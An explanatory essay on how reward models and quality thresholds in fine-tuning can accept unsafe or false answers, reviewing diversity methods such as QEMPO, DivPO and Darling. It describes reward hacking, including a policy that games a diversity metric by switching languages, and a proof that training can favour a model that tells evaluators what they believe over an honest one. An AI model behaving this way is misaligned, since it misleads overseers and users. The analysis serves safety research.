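# Quality thresholds in fine-tuning and what reward models miss about safety and honesty

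## Reward models, quality thresholds and the outputs they accept

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on the preferences of people or of another AI system to score the quality of a response to a prompt. The score is a single number, written r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the response. Developers use it in fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a language model that already produces fluent text learns which of its many possible responses people prefer. The language model being trained is called the policy, because what matters at this stage is the probability it gives to each response. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the policy to produce responses with high scores. Some newer methods aim for varied responses that are all good enough, meaning that their scores reach a quality threshold. The responses to a prompt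 that reach the threshold form its accepted set.

Suppose a user asks how to remove mould from a bathroom ceiling, and four responses score above the threshold of 1.0 (the numbers are invented). The first recommends diluted bleach, gloves and an open window, and scores 2.0. The second recommends detergent, thorough drying and a better extractor fan, and scores 1.5. The third confidently makes the false claim that mould killed with vinegar never comes back, however damp the room, and scores 1.7. The fourth is friendly, well organised and on topic, and scores 1.2, but it advises mixing the bleach with vinegar for extra strength, which gives off chlorine gas.

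The false answer and the dangerous answer lie in the reward model's blind spots, where it accepts responses that are bad in ways people care about. Training that rewards variety pushes the policy to spread its responses across the whole accepted set, including these two. Does such training lead the policy to give unsafe or dishonest responses that the reward model wrongly accepts, and would anyone notice?

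### How a reward model learns its scores

People often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so developers collect comparisons. Labellers see a prompt with two responses and pick the better. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the whole until the numbers account for the labellers' choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

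P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The bleach answer scores 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 higher than the dangerous one, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 labellers in 100 will prefer the bleach answer. Its lead over the false answer is only 0.3, and the prediction falls to 57 in 100. Fitting the model means making the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the labeller's choice. This loss is 0.37 when a labeller picks the bleach answer over the dangerous one and 1.17 when a labeller picks the dangerous one, in which case training pulls the two scores closer together.

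The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged, but a threshold of 1.0 would then accept nearly any response. Because labellers compare responses to the same prompt, a different constant could also be added for each prompt without contradicting the data. A score of 1.0 for mould removal therefore may not mean the same quality as 1.0 for tax advice. Developers fix the zero by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifts the scores so that the human-written summaries in its dataset average 0. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) scales them so that the starting model's own responses have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On that second scale, a threshold of 1.0 requires a response to score at least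 one standard deviation above the starting model's average. This compares the response with other outputs but doesn't guarantee that it is fit to use.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) gives the zero a meaning. It trains its reward model on choices from labellers who can also reject every candidate, and rejecting them all scores 0 by construction. A positive score therefore predicts that a labeller would rather have the response than none. Ordinary preference data don't include the option to reject every candidate.

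The size of a gap is also less informative than it looks. Bradley-Terry estimates how much better one response is than another from how often people choose it, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that frequency can badly misrepresent importance. Suppose 69 in 100 labellers prefer the safe bleach answer to the dangerous one, and the other 31 choose the dangerous one because they do not know about chlorine gas. Suppose 69 in 100 also prefer a tidy layout to a slightly untidy one. Both gaps are 0.8. If the safe and tidy answers have the same score, a threshold low enough to accept the untidy answer also accepts the dangerous one.

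### Three uses of a score

The plainest use is to maximise it, which means training the policy until it gives all its probability to the top-scoring response. Developers rarely do this without a brake, since the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and hard pursuit of a stand-in leads to over-optimisation, the stage at which, as Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, scores go on climbing while real quality declines. The standard objective therefore trades the score against drift:

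maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, and E[r(x, y)] is the average score of its responses. The reference model π_ref is the model as it stood before this training, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from it. The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Training is anchored if it includes such a penalty and unanchored otherwise. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

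The remaining use is to require only that the score reach a threshold. Scoring above the threshold then brings no further benefit, so another criterion must determine how the policy distributes its probability. The methods discussed here use entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads. For example, in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) seek the highest entropy among policies whose mean score reaches a set level.

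Entropy is −Σ π(y) log₂ π(y), and KL divergence is Σ π(y) log₂ (π(y) / π_ref(y)). Both are summed over the possible responses y, and both are in bits because the logarithms are base 2. In this example, the four mould answers are the only possible responses, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 40, 40, 15 and 5 per cent.

| Policy | Bleach | Detergent | False | Dangerous | Entropy | KL from reference |
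|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Maximise the score | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.32 |
| Trade score against drift | 52% | 31% | 14% | 3% | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Reach the threshold, spread evenly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.00 | 0.43 |

The third row uses the known solution to the penalised objective, in which the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here β = 1, and the penalty uses natural logarithms. A response that the reference model seldom writes therefore stays rare unless its score is exceptionally high. The dangerous answer, which was already rare and has the lowest score, drops from 5 to 3 per cent.

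In the last row, the policy is spread evenly, so the reference model's probabilities no longer matter. False and dangerous answers together rise from 20 per cent to 50, though every response still clears the threshold. The KL divergence does little to reveal this increase. At 0.43 bits, the even spread is only a third as far from the reference model as the maximising policy, which produces no bad answers. KL divergence measures how far a distribution has moved, but not whether it moved towards good answers or bad ones. Entropy has the same limitation. Pan and colleagues note that a policy spread over satisfactory answers can have the same entropy as one spread over poor answers, which is why they add a requirement on quality.

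The maximising policy does well here only because the best answer happens to have the top score, so this example doesn't show that maximising is safer. If the false answer had scored 2.1, the maximising policy would write it every time, while the even spread would write it one time in four.

Thresholds also vary in strictness. A per-output constraint requires every response to score at least 1.0. An average constraint, such as the one Pan and colleagues use, requires only that the mean reach 1.0, so a policy that scores 2.0 half the time and 0 the other half satisfies it even though half of its outputs fall below the threshold.

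### Two causes of a blind spot

The dangerous answer and the false answer may have got past the reward model for quite different reasons.

Suppose that no labeller ever saw a response that recommended mixing cleaning products. The reward model has learned from other pairs that people like clear steps and a helpful tone, so it gives a high score to a dangerous answer that has both. This is a failure of coverage, which is how well the reward model's training data represent the outputs that the policy will produce. Coverage depends on the policy as much as on the data. Liu and colleagues point out that developers fit the reward model on one distribution of responses, training then shifts the policy to another, and accuracy on the first does not guarantee accuracy on the second. More of the same data does not necessarily help. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental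 Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many reward functions can fit the same comparisons, even if the number of comparisons is unlimited. Those functions can still give different scores to responses of a kind the labellers never saw.

Now suppose that labellers did see the claim about vinegar, many times over. They found it clear and confident, had no means of checking it, and preferred it to a correct but hedged answer. A reward model that gives the false answer a high score is then predicting their preferences correctly, but those preferences are not a measure of truth. Casper and colleagues distinguish human approval, which reward models learn, from human benefit, which they do not. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the same problem to compression. People want truthfulness, helpfulness and safety, which are separate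 things, but a single score has to represent all of them, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score.

In principle, showing the output to the original labellers under the original instructions can tell the causes apart. If they reject it, the reward model generalised badly, and adding comparisons that include such outputs should help. If they approve of it, more comparisons will only confirm the high score, and the remedy has to be a different question, better-informed labellers or a separate measure. Many real cases will be mixed; for example, a labeller who knows no chemistry might also approve of the dangerous answer.

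### Safety, truthfulness and honesty

A response is unsafe if a user who followed it could come to serious harm, as in the bleach and vinegar example, or if it gives real help to someone who means to harm others. Safety also depends on the prompt. Saying that bleach and vinegar produce chlorine is a useful warning in one conversation but may help someone cause harm in another. A response can also be safe without being useful, as some refusals are.

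Truthfulness and honesty are easier to confuse. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as truthful if everything it states is true, and as honest if it believes everything it states. Truthfulness is checked against the world and honesty against the system's beliefs. A language model that has absorbed the vinegar claim from bad websites and repeats it is honest but untruthful. If the model has learned that mould returns in damp rooms, but makes the vinegar claim because users enjoy good news, it is both untruthful and dishonest. A model that states a fact it believes to be false is truthful but dishonest.

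All this assumes that a language model has beliefs and that someone can find out what they are. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided it answers related questions consistently. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as operationally undefined when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

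Researchers also disagree about how much honesty requires. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as one that reports whatever the system considers most probable. A model that is 55 per cent sure of the vinegar claim and asserts it flatly meets that definition. It lacks what *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) calls epistemic honesty, which includes being open about the limits of one's knowledge and expressing uncertainty. This wider definition is better for judging fine-tuned models, because labellers can reward a confident tone without rewarding any particular falsehood. Honesty therefore means saying what one believes and how sure one is, which is different from truthfulness, or saying what is true.

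### Producing a bad output and recognising it

A policy can write a bad response without anybody recognising it as bad. If the reward model is the only check, bad responses in its blind spots never count as failures. The average score looks healthy, and the share of outputs above the threshold can be 100 per cent, as in the last row of the table, where half the answers are bad. Casper and colleagues warn that developers commonly evaluate a reward model by human approval, the same signal that trained it, so failures in training and evaluation tend to coincide.

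An independent judge (a person or model that rates outputs but played no part in the training signal) helps to the extent that its knowledge differs from the labellers'. If 1,000 responses from the evenly spread policy include 500 bad ones, 250 false and 250 dangerous, a judge who knows chemistry but nothing about mould will report only 250. If that count later drops to 100, the policy may have improved, or it may have moved to faults that this judge cannot detect.

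Friedl and colleagues prove that the gap can arise even when the training feedback contains no errors. Suppose an evaluator judges every training answer correctly but would misjudge some answers to questions outside the training set. A system that answers honestly and a system that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe then earn the same reward in training. A training method that selects only for capable performance may therefore produce the second system. On questions where the evaluator is mistaken, that system gives the false answer the evaluator believes, and the evaluator marks it correct.

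## How training against a quality threshold changes what a model writes

After threshold training, a model's responses depend on whether the threshold applies to each response or only to the average, and on whether training is anchored to the reference model. Most existing methods don't spread the policy evenly over every acceptable response, which looks risky because it makes a barely acceptable answer as likely as the best one.

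Interest in these methods comes from evidence that preference training can narrow a model's outputs. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) review this evidence in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, along with evidence that a KL penalty alone does not preserve diversity. In their own experiments, they measured how often two answers to the same prompt matched, for models and for people. On survey questions, answers from three of the four models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. Models can also be too diverse, and on programming tasks some models' solutions were more varied than those of human programmers. More entropy is therefore not an improvement in itself, and a method that maximises it needs a constraint.

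### A constraint on the mean score

In QEMPO, the entropy-maximising method of Pan and colleagues, this job falls to the requirement that the mean score be at least R, the mean that ordinary RLHF reaches. The solution takes a few lines to derive. For a fixed prompt, write r(y) for the score of response y, and combine the entropy, the quality requirement and the rule that probabilities add up to one:

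L = −Σ π(y) ln π(y) + λ (Σ π(y) r(y) − R) + μ (Σ π(y) − 1)

The multipliers λ and μ are the prices of the two requirements. At the maximum, a small change in any one probability leaves L unchanged, so the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

−ln π(y) − 1 + λ r(y) + μ = 0

Solving for π(y) and rescaling gives the QEMPO policy:

π(y) = e^(λ r(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(λ r(y))

Probability still rises exponentially with the score. If λ is 10, a response that scores 1.0 is e^4, or about 55, times as likely as one that scores 0.6, even if both are well above any threshold the developer had in mind. No response's probability drops to zero, however low its score.

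R determines λ. If a uniform distribution over all responses already averages R or more, the constraint has no effect and λ is zero. Otherwise the constraint binds and the mean is exactly R, because a policy with a higher mean could gain entropy by lowering it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) sets out the standard result that the mean rises steadily with λ, so each attainable R corresponds to a single λ. Individual outputs can still score well above or below R, because high scores offset low ones in the mean.

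Ordinary RLHF is also a threshold method. Pan and colleagues prove that its policy, proportional to π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β), is the closest to the reference model of all policies whose mean score reaches R. QEMPO maximises entropy, which is the same as staying as close as possible to a uniform distribution. RLHF and QEMPO can therefore meet the same threshold while staying close to different distributions.

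For the four mould answers, the RLHF policy with β = 1 has a mean score of 1.78 and writes the false or the dangerous answer 17 per cent of the time. QEMPO reaches the same mean with λ at about 2.27, but writes one of those two answers 34 per cent of the time. The gain in entropy is small, from 1.57 to 1.72 bits. A developer who watched only the average score would miss the rise in bad answers. They became more common because the reference model seldom wrote them and QEMPO ignores the reference model. With a worse reference model, the comparison could go the other way. As Pan and colleagues point out, anchoring to the reference model does harm where that model gives high probability to responses nobody wants.

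A uniform distribution does little harm when there are only four possible answers, but over real text it is almost entirely noise. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments from which it builds text) can produce about 10^470 different strings of 100 tokens. One good response outweighs all that noise only if λ times the gap in score exceeds about 1,080. At λ = 250, the value in QEMPO's main experiments, the gap must be more than 4.3 points. Without an anchor, the solution therefore relies on the reward model giving very low scores to strings unlike anything its labellers saw. In practice, training starts from a fluent model and moves in small steps, which is a kind of anchor that the formula leaves out.

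### Keeping part of the anchor

QEMPO-KL, a variant by Pan and colleagues, also limits the KL divergence from the reference model. It has two multipliers, λ₁ for quality and λ₂ for divergence, and its solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(λ₂/(λ₂+1)) · e^(λ₁ r(y)/(λ₂+1))

The exponent on π_ref lies between 0 and 1, so it raises small probabilities more than large ones. An exponent of 0.5 turns 0.9 into 0.95 and 0.3 into 0.55 before rescaling. When λ₁/λ₂ equals 1/β, the result is a flatter version of the RLHF policy, with the responses in the same order of likelihood but their probabilities closer together. For the mould question, setting both multipliers to 1 gives the false answer a probability of 21 per cent and the dangerous one 9 per cent, a total of 30 per cent.

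Taken literally, though, the definition of QEMPO-KL allows no gain, because only the RLHF policy satisfies it. Pan and colleagues set both the required mean and the permitted divergence to those of the RLHF policy. They prove that no policy with that mean is closer to the reference model, and Dymetman shows that for bounded scores no other policy with that mean is equally close. Any flatter policy therefore breaks at least one limit, so QEMPO-KL can add diversity only by relaxing the requirements. The flatter policy in the mould example breaks both limits, with its mean falling from 1.78 to 1.71 and its divergence growing from 0.04 to 0.05 bits.

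Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had already derived the same family of policies in a different way in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into an entropy bonus with weight α and a penalty with weight β on responses that are improbable under the reference model. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · e^(r(y)/α). With α = (λ₂+1)/λ₁ and β = λ₂/λ₁, this is the QEMPO-KL policy.

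Their argument for the split is based on disagreement among labellers. If 80 per cent of people prefer one response to another, β is 0.1 and the reference model favours neither, the RLHF policy produces the popular response 99.9999 per cent of the time. With the same reference model and α = 1, Soft Preference Learning produces the two responses 80 and 20 per cent of the time, matching people's preferences. That is attractive for a question such as how best to reduce income inequality, where minority views should be represented.

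Representing labellers in proportion is less attractive for the mould question. If 31 labellers in 100 again choose the dangerous answer over the bleach answer, a proportional policy with only these two answers to choose from recommends the dangerous mixture 31 per cent of the time. Ordinary RLHF with β = 0.1 recommends it about 3 times in 10,000. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. Labellers disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in one of their datasets, much of it probably at random, and where disagreement is only noise, giving the majority extra weight works like a vote. Sharp policies suppress mistakes made by a minority of labellers and amplify those made by a majority, while diverse policies keep both at roughly their original rates.

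Slocum and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a test of honesty in this line of work. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave its chosen letter with how often such choices were right. Standard preference training made the model overconfident compared with its starting point. Soft Preference Learning with a larger entropy bonus brought confidence and accuracy closer together than they had been before training, at similar accuracy. Honesty includes conveying how sure one is, so this is evidence in favour of diversity. However, users do not see letter probabilities, and a model that calibrates them well may still write every answer in the same assured tone.

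### A floor under every response

Requiring every output to reach the threshold limits which responses the policy may write but doesn't favour any of the allowed ones, so entropy is highest when they are all equally likely. This is close to the ideal policy Pan and colleagues describe, which gives almost all its probability to satisfactory responses and shares it equally among them. QEMPO's formula produces equal shares only if the score has just two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. If the score is graded, the formula gives more probability to higher-scoring responses.

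In a larger invented example, a prompt has 10,000 possible answers, and the share of dishonest ones grows as the score falls. The table shows how four policies differ in where they put their probability.

| Score | Number of answers | Dishonest among them | Even spread over 0.6 and above | Proportional to e^(10r) | Proportional to e^(8r) | Maximise the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 24% | 13% | 100% |
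| 0.8 | 90 | 10% | 9% | 29% | 23% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 900 | 20% | 90% | 40% | 46% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 9,000 | 50% | 0% | 7% | 19% | 0% |
| **Mean score** | | | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| **Dishonest outputs** | | | 18.9% | 14.5% | 20.8% | 0% |

The even spread puts nine tenths of its probability at the threshold, because most of the acceptable answers are there. This is the behaviour that people fear from threshold training. The QEMPO policy with λ = 10 favours better answers and is less often dishonest, although 7 per cent of its outputs come from the group that a floor would have excluded, and those outputs account for a quarter of its dishonesty. With λ = 8, QEMPO has the same mean score as the even spread, but it writes an unacceptable answer 19 per cent of the time and is slightly more dishonest overall. At equal mean scores, the constraint on the average does worse here because it allows unacceptable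 answers, not because it explores the edge of the accepted set.

Whether a QEMPO policy mostly writes excellent answers or mediocre ones depends on how many possible responses there are at each score and how likely each one is. The total probability of a group of responses with score r is proportional to the number of responses in it multiplied by e^(λr). Suppose λ = 10, with nine times as many possible answers at 0.8 as at 1.0, and ten times as many at 0.6 as at 0.8. Each drop of 0.2 makes an individual answer about 7 times less likely, so the lower-scoring group has the higher total probability each time. The drop from 0.6 to 0.2 makes each answer about 55 times less likely, which a tenfold increase in number doesn't offset. In real text, the number of responses can grow very quickly as the score falls, since a long response can often be a little worse in an enormous number of ways. Pan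 and colleagues do not report how this number grows, and without it the formula can't be used to predict how close to the threshold a trained model will write.

The order of the policies also depends on the best-scoring answers being honest. If one more dishonest answer is added, a confident claim that the model has learned is false, and the reward model scores it 1.1, the maximising policy writes it every time. Its dishonest share rises from 0 to 100 per cent, while the even spread's rises only from 18.9 to 19.0 per cent. With λ kept at 10, the QEMPO policy writes the new answer 6 per cent of the time and is dishonest 19.7 per cent of the time overall. The maximiser is therefore extremely sensitive to a single error at the top of the scale, the even spread is sensitive to how common errors are across the whole accepted set, and QEMPO is sensitive to both, but less so.

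### What happened when QEMPO trained real models

Pan and colleagues tested their methods in two ways. In the offline experiments, they fine-tuned four models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a fixed dataset that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. They then asked each model the two-round questions of MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat ability, and sampled 16 responses in each round. Their diversity score averages variety in vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated quality. Each cell in the table below gives the diversity score first and the MT-Bench score second.

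| Model | Before training | RLHF | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL | Soft Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.29 / 6.00 | 40.36 / 6.30 | 42.90 / 6.54 | 42.52 / 6.43 | 42.71 / 6.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.29 / 5.32 | 41.79 / 5.68 | 43.77 / 5.82 | 44.10 / 5.55 | 43.63 / 5.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.33 / 7.78 | 36.95 / 7.90 | 38.72 / 7.92 | 38.34 / 7.96 | 40.75 / 7.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.51 / 7.67 | 38.03 / 7.80 | 39.24 / 7.84 | 39.74 / 7.31 | 37.19 / 6.71 |

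QEMPO beats RLHF on both diversity and quality for all four models. The gains in diversity are modest but clearly larger than the variation between runs. The gains in quality are convincing only for the two small models; for the larger ones they are 0.02 and 0.04, within the noise. On Llama-3.1-8B, QEMPO loses less diversity than RLHF but still leaves the model slightly less diverse than before training.

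Soft Preference Learning and QEMPO-KL have algebraically identical losses for preference pairs once their weights are matched. Pan and colleagues attribute Soft Preference Learning's poor results on the Llama models to its separate treatment of entropy and the reference model, but that treatment cannot explain the difference. The likelier cause is the choice of weights or some other detail of the training runs.

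These experiments barely use the threshold. Pan and colleagues chose λ by hand, at 250 for all four models, and the offline loss neither computes R nor checks whether the policy reaches it. The λ needed to reach a given quality depends on the starting model. Dymetman shows this for the simplest case, where each output is either valid or invalid and the aim is for 90 per cent to be valid. A model that starts with 10 per cent valid outputs needs a multiplier of 4.4, one that starts at 50 per cent needs 2.2, and one that starts at 90 per cent needs none. The proof that QEMPO has higher entropy than QEMPO-KL also doesn't cover the hand-picked values, because at these settings it requires λ to be no more than about 71. On both Llama models, QEMPO-KL was more diverse than QEMPO.

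More important for safety, offline training does not explore, because the policy generates no responses during training for a reward model to score. The loss raises the probability of the better response in each fixed pair relative to the worse one. This may still change how the model behaves on other prompts, but the training cannot search for high-scoring responses outside the dataset, including those in a reward model's blind spots.

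The online experiments do involve exploration. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,000 mathematics problems, sampling ten responses to each and rewarding those that an automatic checker, xVerify, judged to match the known answer. They report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. QEMPO and RLHF performed about equally well with a single attempt. QEMPO did better as k grew, especially on the harder datasets, because varied attempts are more likely to include one that works. Pass@k suits problems where a checker is available, but it ignores wrong attempts, so a model that is right once in 100 tries gets full marks at k = 100. A high score at large k therefore doesn't show that a model is reliable for someone who asks a question once and cannot check the reply.

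In these runs, entropy at first rose out of control and reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues traced the failure to problems the model answered incorrectly. These offered no reward to gain, but spreading the policy out further could still lower the training loss. The policy therefore spread over wrong answers, and its quality declined again. They fixed this by applying the entropy term only where the outputs were correct, which in their sample code means only when every response in the group is correct.

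QEMPO's average constraint let the model vary its outputs in any way as long as mean quality held up, and in practice it did not. The repaired version rewards variety only among outputs that pass a test, which is much closer to a minimum standard for every response. In mathematics, the test compares results with a known answer. For open-ended questions, a developer would probably have to replace "correct" with "scores above the threshold". Training would then reward variety wherever the reward model approves, including among responses whose flaws it misses. Pan and colleagues did not run that experiment, which would test the fear about threshold training most directly.

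They also did not measure safety or honesty. They report diversity, judged quality, pass@k and MMLU scores. The MMLU scores hardly changed, which shows that the models kept their knowledge, but not that they used it truthfully in free text. GPT-4o may have marked down obvious falsehoods or dangerous recommendations, but a rating of overall chat quality cannot separate those faults from dull writing.

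### Picking and rewarding single responses

Two other methods act on individual outputs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced DivPO, which changes the pairs of responses a model learns from. For each prompt, the model writes a pool of responses and a reward model scores them. Standard practice is to train the model toward the best response and away from the worst. DivPO trains it toward the most unusual of the responses near the top score and away from the most ordinary of those near the bottom. A parameter ρ defines "near" as a percentage of the range of scores in the pool. If the scores run from 0.10 to 0.20 and ρ is 30 per cent, a response needs at least 0.17 to qualify as good. Because the threshold is relative to the pool, some responses qualify even if all of them are bad.

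DivPO comes closer than QEMPO to the feared behaviour. In one version, the "most unusual" response is the one the model is least likely to write, so training is designed to raise the probability of acceptable responses that the model hardly ever writes. A penalty still discourages drift, and DivPO can only choose among responses that the model has produced (100 per prompt in one task).

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on creative tasks. When asked to invent a character, Llama-3.1-8B named it Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. Repeated rounds of DivPO raised the average share of unique names, cities and jobs from 24 to 54 per cent, while ordinary preference training on the same task cut it to 9 per cent. When the task was to list five words for a story, DivPO with ρ at 30 per cent gave 74.6 per cent more diversity than ordinary preference training and a 6.4 per cent lower reward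 score. In another test, the model expanded such lists into full stories. As ρ rose from 1 to 50 per cent, the number of different words rose from 709 to 921 and the average reward score fell from 0.164 to 0.153, below the untrained model's 0.161. So outputs do drift towards the lower edge of the accepted set as it widens. Poorly chosen story words are harmless, and the experiments did not measure what else might appear at that edge.

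Lanchantin and colleagues did find one small blind spot in the reward model, ArmoRM, which did not penalise responses that broke the five-word rule. When they evaluated the models, they set the score of such responses to zero by hand. They could do this because breaches of the five-word rule are easy to check for, unlike false claims about mould.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Darling, which multiplies each response's quality score by its diversity and uses no threshold. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and a classifier decides which of them mean the same thing. A response's diversity is the share of the others that differ from it. If two of four jokes about programming make the same pun, those two each have a diversity of 2/3 and the other two have 1. A unique response with a quality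 of 0.6 earns a reward of 0.6, while one with a quality of 0.8 and a diversity of 0.5 earns only 0.4. Because Darling multiplies the scores, adding a constant to every quality score for a prompt can change which responses earn the most. The same shift leaves RLHF and QEMPO policies unchanged at given values of β and λ.

Darling's results are the strongest of any method here. Li and colleagues trained online with a learned reward model, so the model really did explore against a learned score. They compared Darling with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards quality alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO cut the number of distinct responses on a novelty benchmark from 5.28 to 2.08, while Darling raised it to 5.49. Darling also won 55 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, against 49 for GRPO and 32 for the untrained model. In competition mathematics, with a checker in place of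 the reward model, Darling improved both pass@1 and pass@128. GPT-4o took no part in the training signal, so it should have rated the Darling model lower if exploration had led to outputs that only the reward model scored highly. This is some evidence that diversity need not cause general over-optimisation, though it is little help in judging faults that GPT-4o would also miss.

One of their examples shows how such faults could arise. A user asks for a single shop for a leather wallet and says no explanation is needed. The original 70-billion-parameter model replies "Amazon" all four times. After Darling training, the model names Fossil, Bellroy and Coach, and adds details about warranties, customer reviews, anti-theft lining and prices. Two of the four replies name the same shop but give different reasons, which Li and colleagues count as a meaningful difference. The new answers are more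 varied and probably more interesting, but they also contain many more factual claims, which neither the reward model nor the diversity classifier could check.

The diversity measure can also fail, so a method that rewards quality and diversity with separate automatic measures can go wrong through either one. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of word sequences that appear in no other response, the policy learned to raise its diversity score on math problems by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

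### Filtering the reference model

A developer can also require every response to meet a minimum standard while anchoring the model to a reference model. The target is then the reference model with all unacceptable responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up in proportion. Dymetman calls this the filtered model and shows that, of all policies that produce only acceptable responses, it is the closest to the reference model.

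Filtering gives no protection against the reward model's blind spots, but it does not increase the share of bad responses among those that clear the threshold, as an even spread can. If 35 per cent of the reference model's outputs are acceptable, every acceptable response becomes about 2.9 times as likely, whether it is good or merely scores well, so a response the reference model almost never writes remains very rare. In the mould example, all four answers clear the threshold of 1.0, so filtering changes nothing. The false and dangerous answers keep their original 20 per cent share, compared with 50 per cent under the even spread.

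Training a model to match this target is harder than defining it. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) worked with formal mathematics, where the program Lean checks whether each proof is correct. They argue that standard reinforcement learning aims at roughly the right target but measures distance to it in a way that tolerates missing large parts of it. On one problem, a model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof 16 times out of 16. Their own method has a setting, α, that controls which errors training penalizes most. When α is near 1, training strongly penalizes incorrect outputs and the model settles on a few reliable solutions, while near 0 it strongly penalizes neglecting any correct solution. With α at 0.25, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than any rival, but it failed more often on the first attempt.

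Dymetman shows the same trade-off in a model small enough to calculate exactly. Its 27 possible outputs are sequences of three symbols, and the nine that start and end with the same symbol are valid. Each symbol the policy generates can depend only on the one before it, so the policy cannot represent the filtered model. Under the standard objective, as the weight on validity increases, the policy first concentrates on the three sequences that repeat one symbol, then puts more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single one. Among policies with this limit, the one that best covers all nine valid sequences produces valid outputs only 39 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 35 per cent before training.

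A language model is far more capable than this toy, but it too can only approximate the set of responses that a reward model accepts. Training it to cover the whole set can therefore make it produce some responses that the reward model would reject. Kruszewski and colleagues recognise this risk in their ethics statement, noting that a failed proof does little harm but that looser adherence to constraints could be more worrying when the constraints govern how a model behaves.

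## The view that a threshold is safer than maximising the reward

The case for a threshold rests on the claim that a reward model's highest scores are its least reliable. If that is true, stopping at a "good enough" score keeps most of the real improvement and avoids the range where score and quality diverge. The classic evidence comes from a 2022 experiment on models that are now several generations old.

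### Measuring over-optimisation

To find the point where quality stops rising with the reward score, researchers have to measure quality many times, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy and recorded the gold score during the optimisation.

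They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

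Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain (this β is not the penalty weight in RLHF). Setting the derivative to zero shows that best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β. It loses its whole gain at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), which means picking from about 150 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results at n = 60,000.

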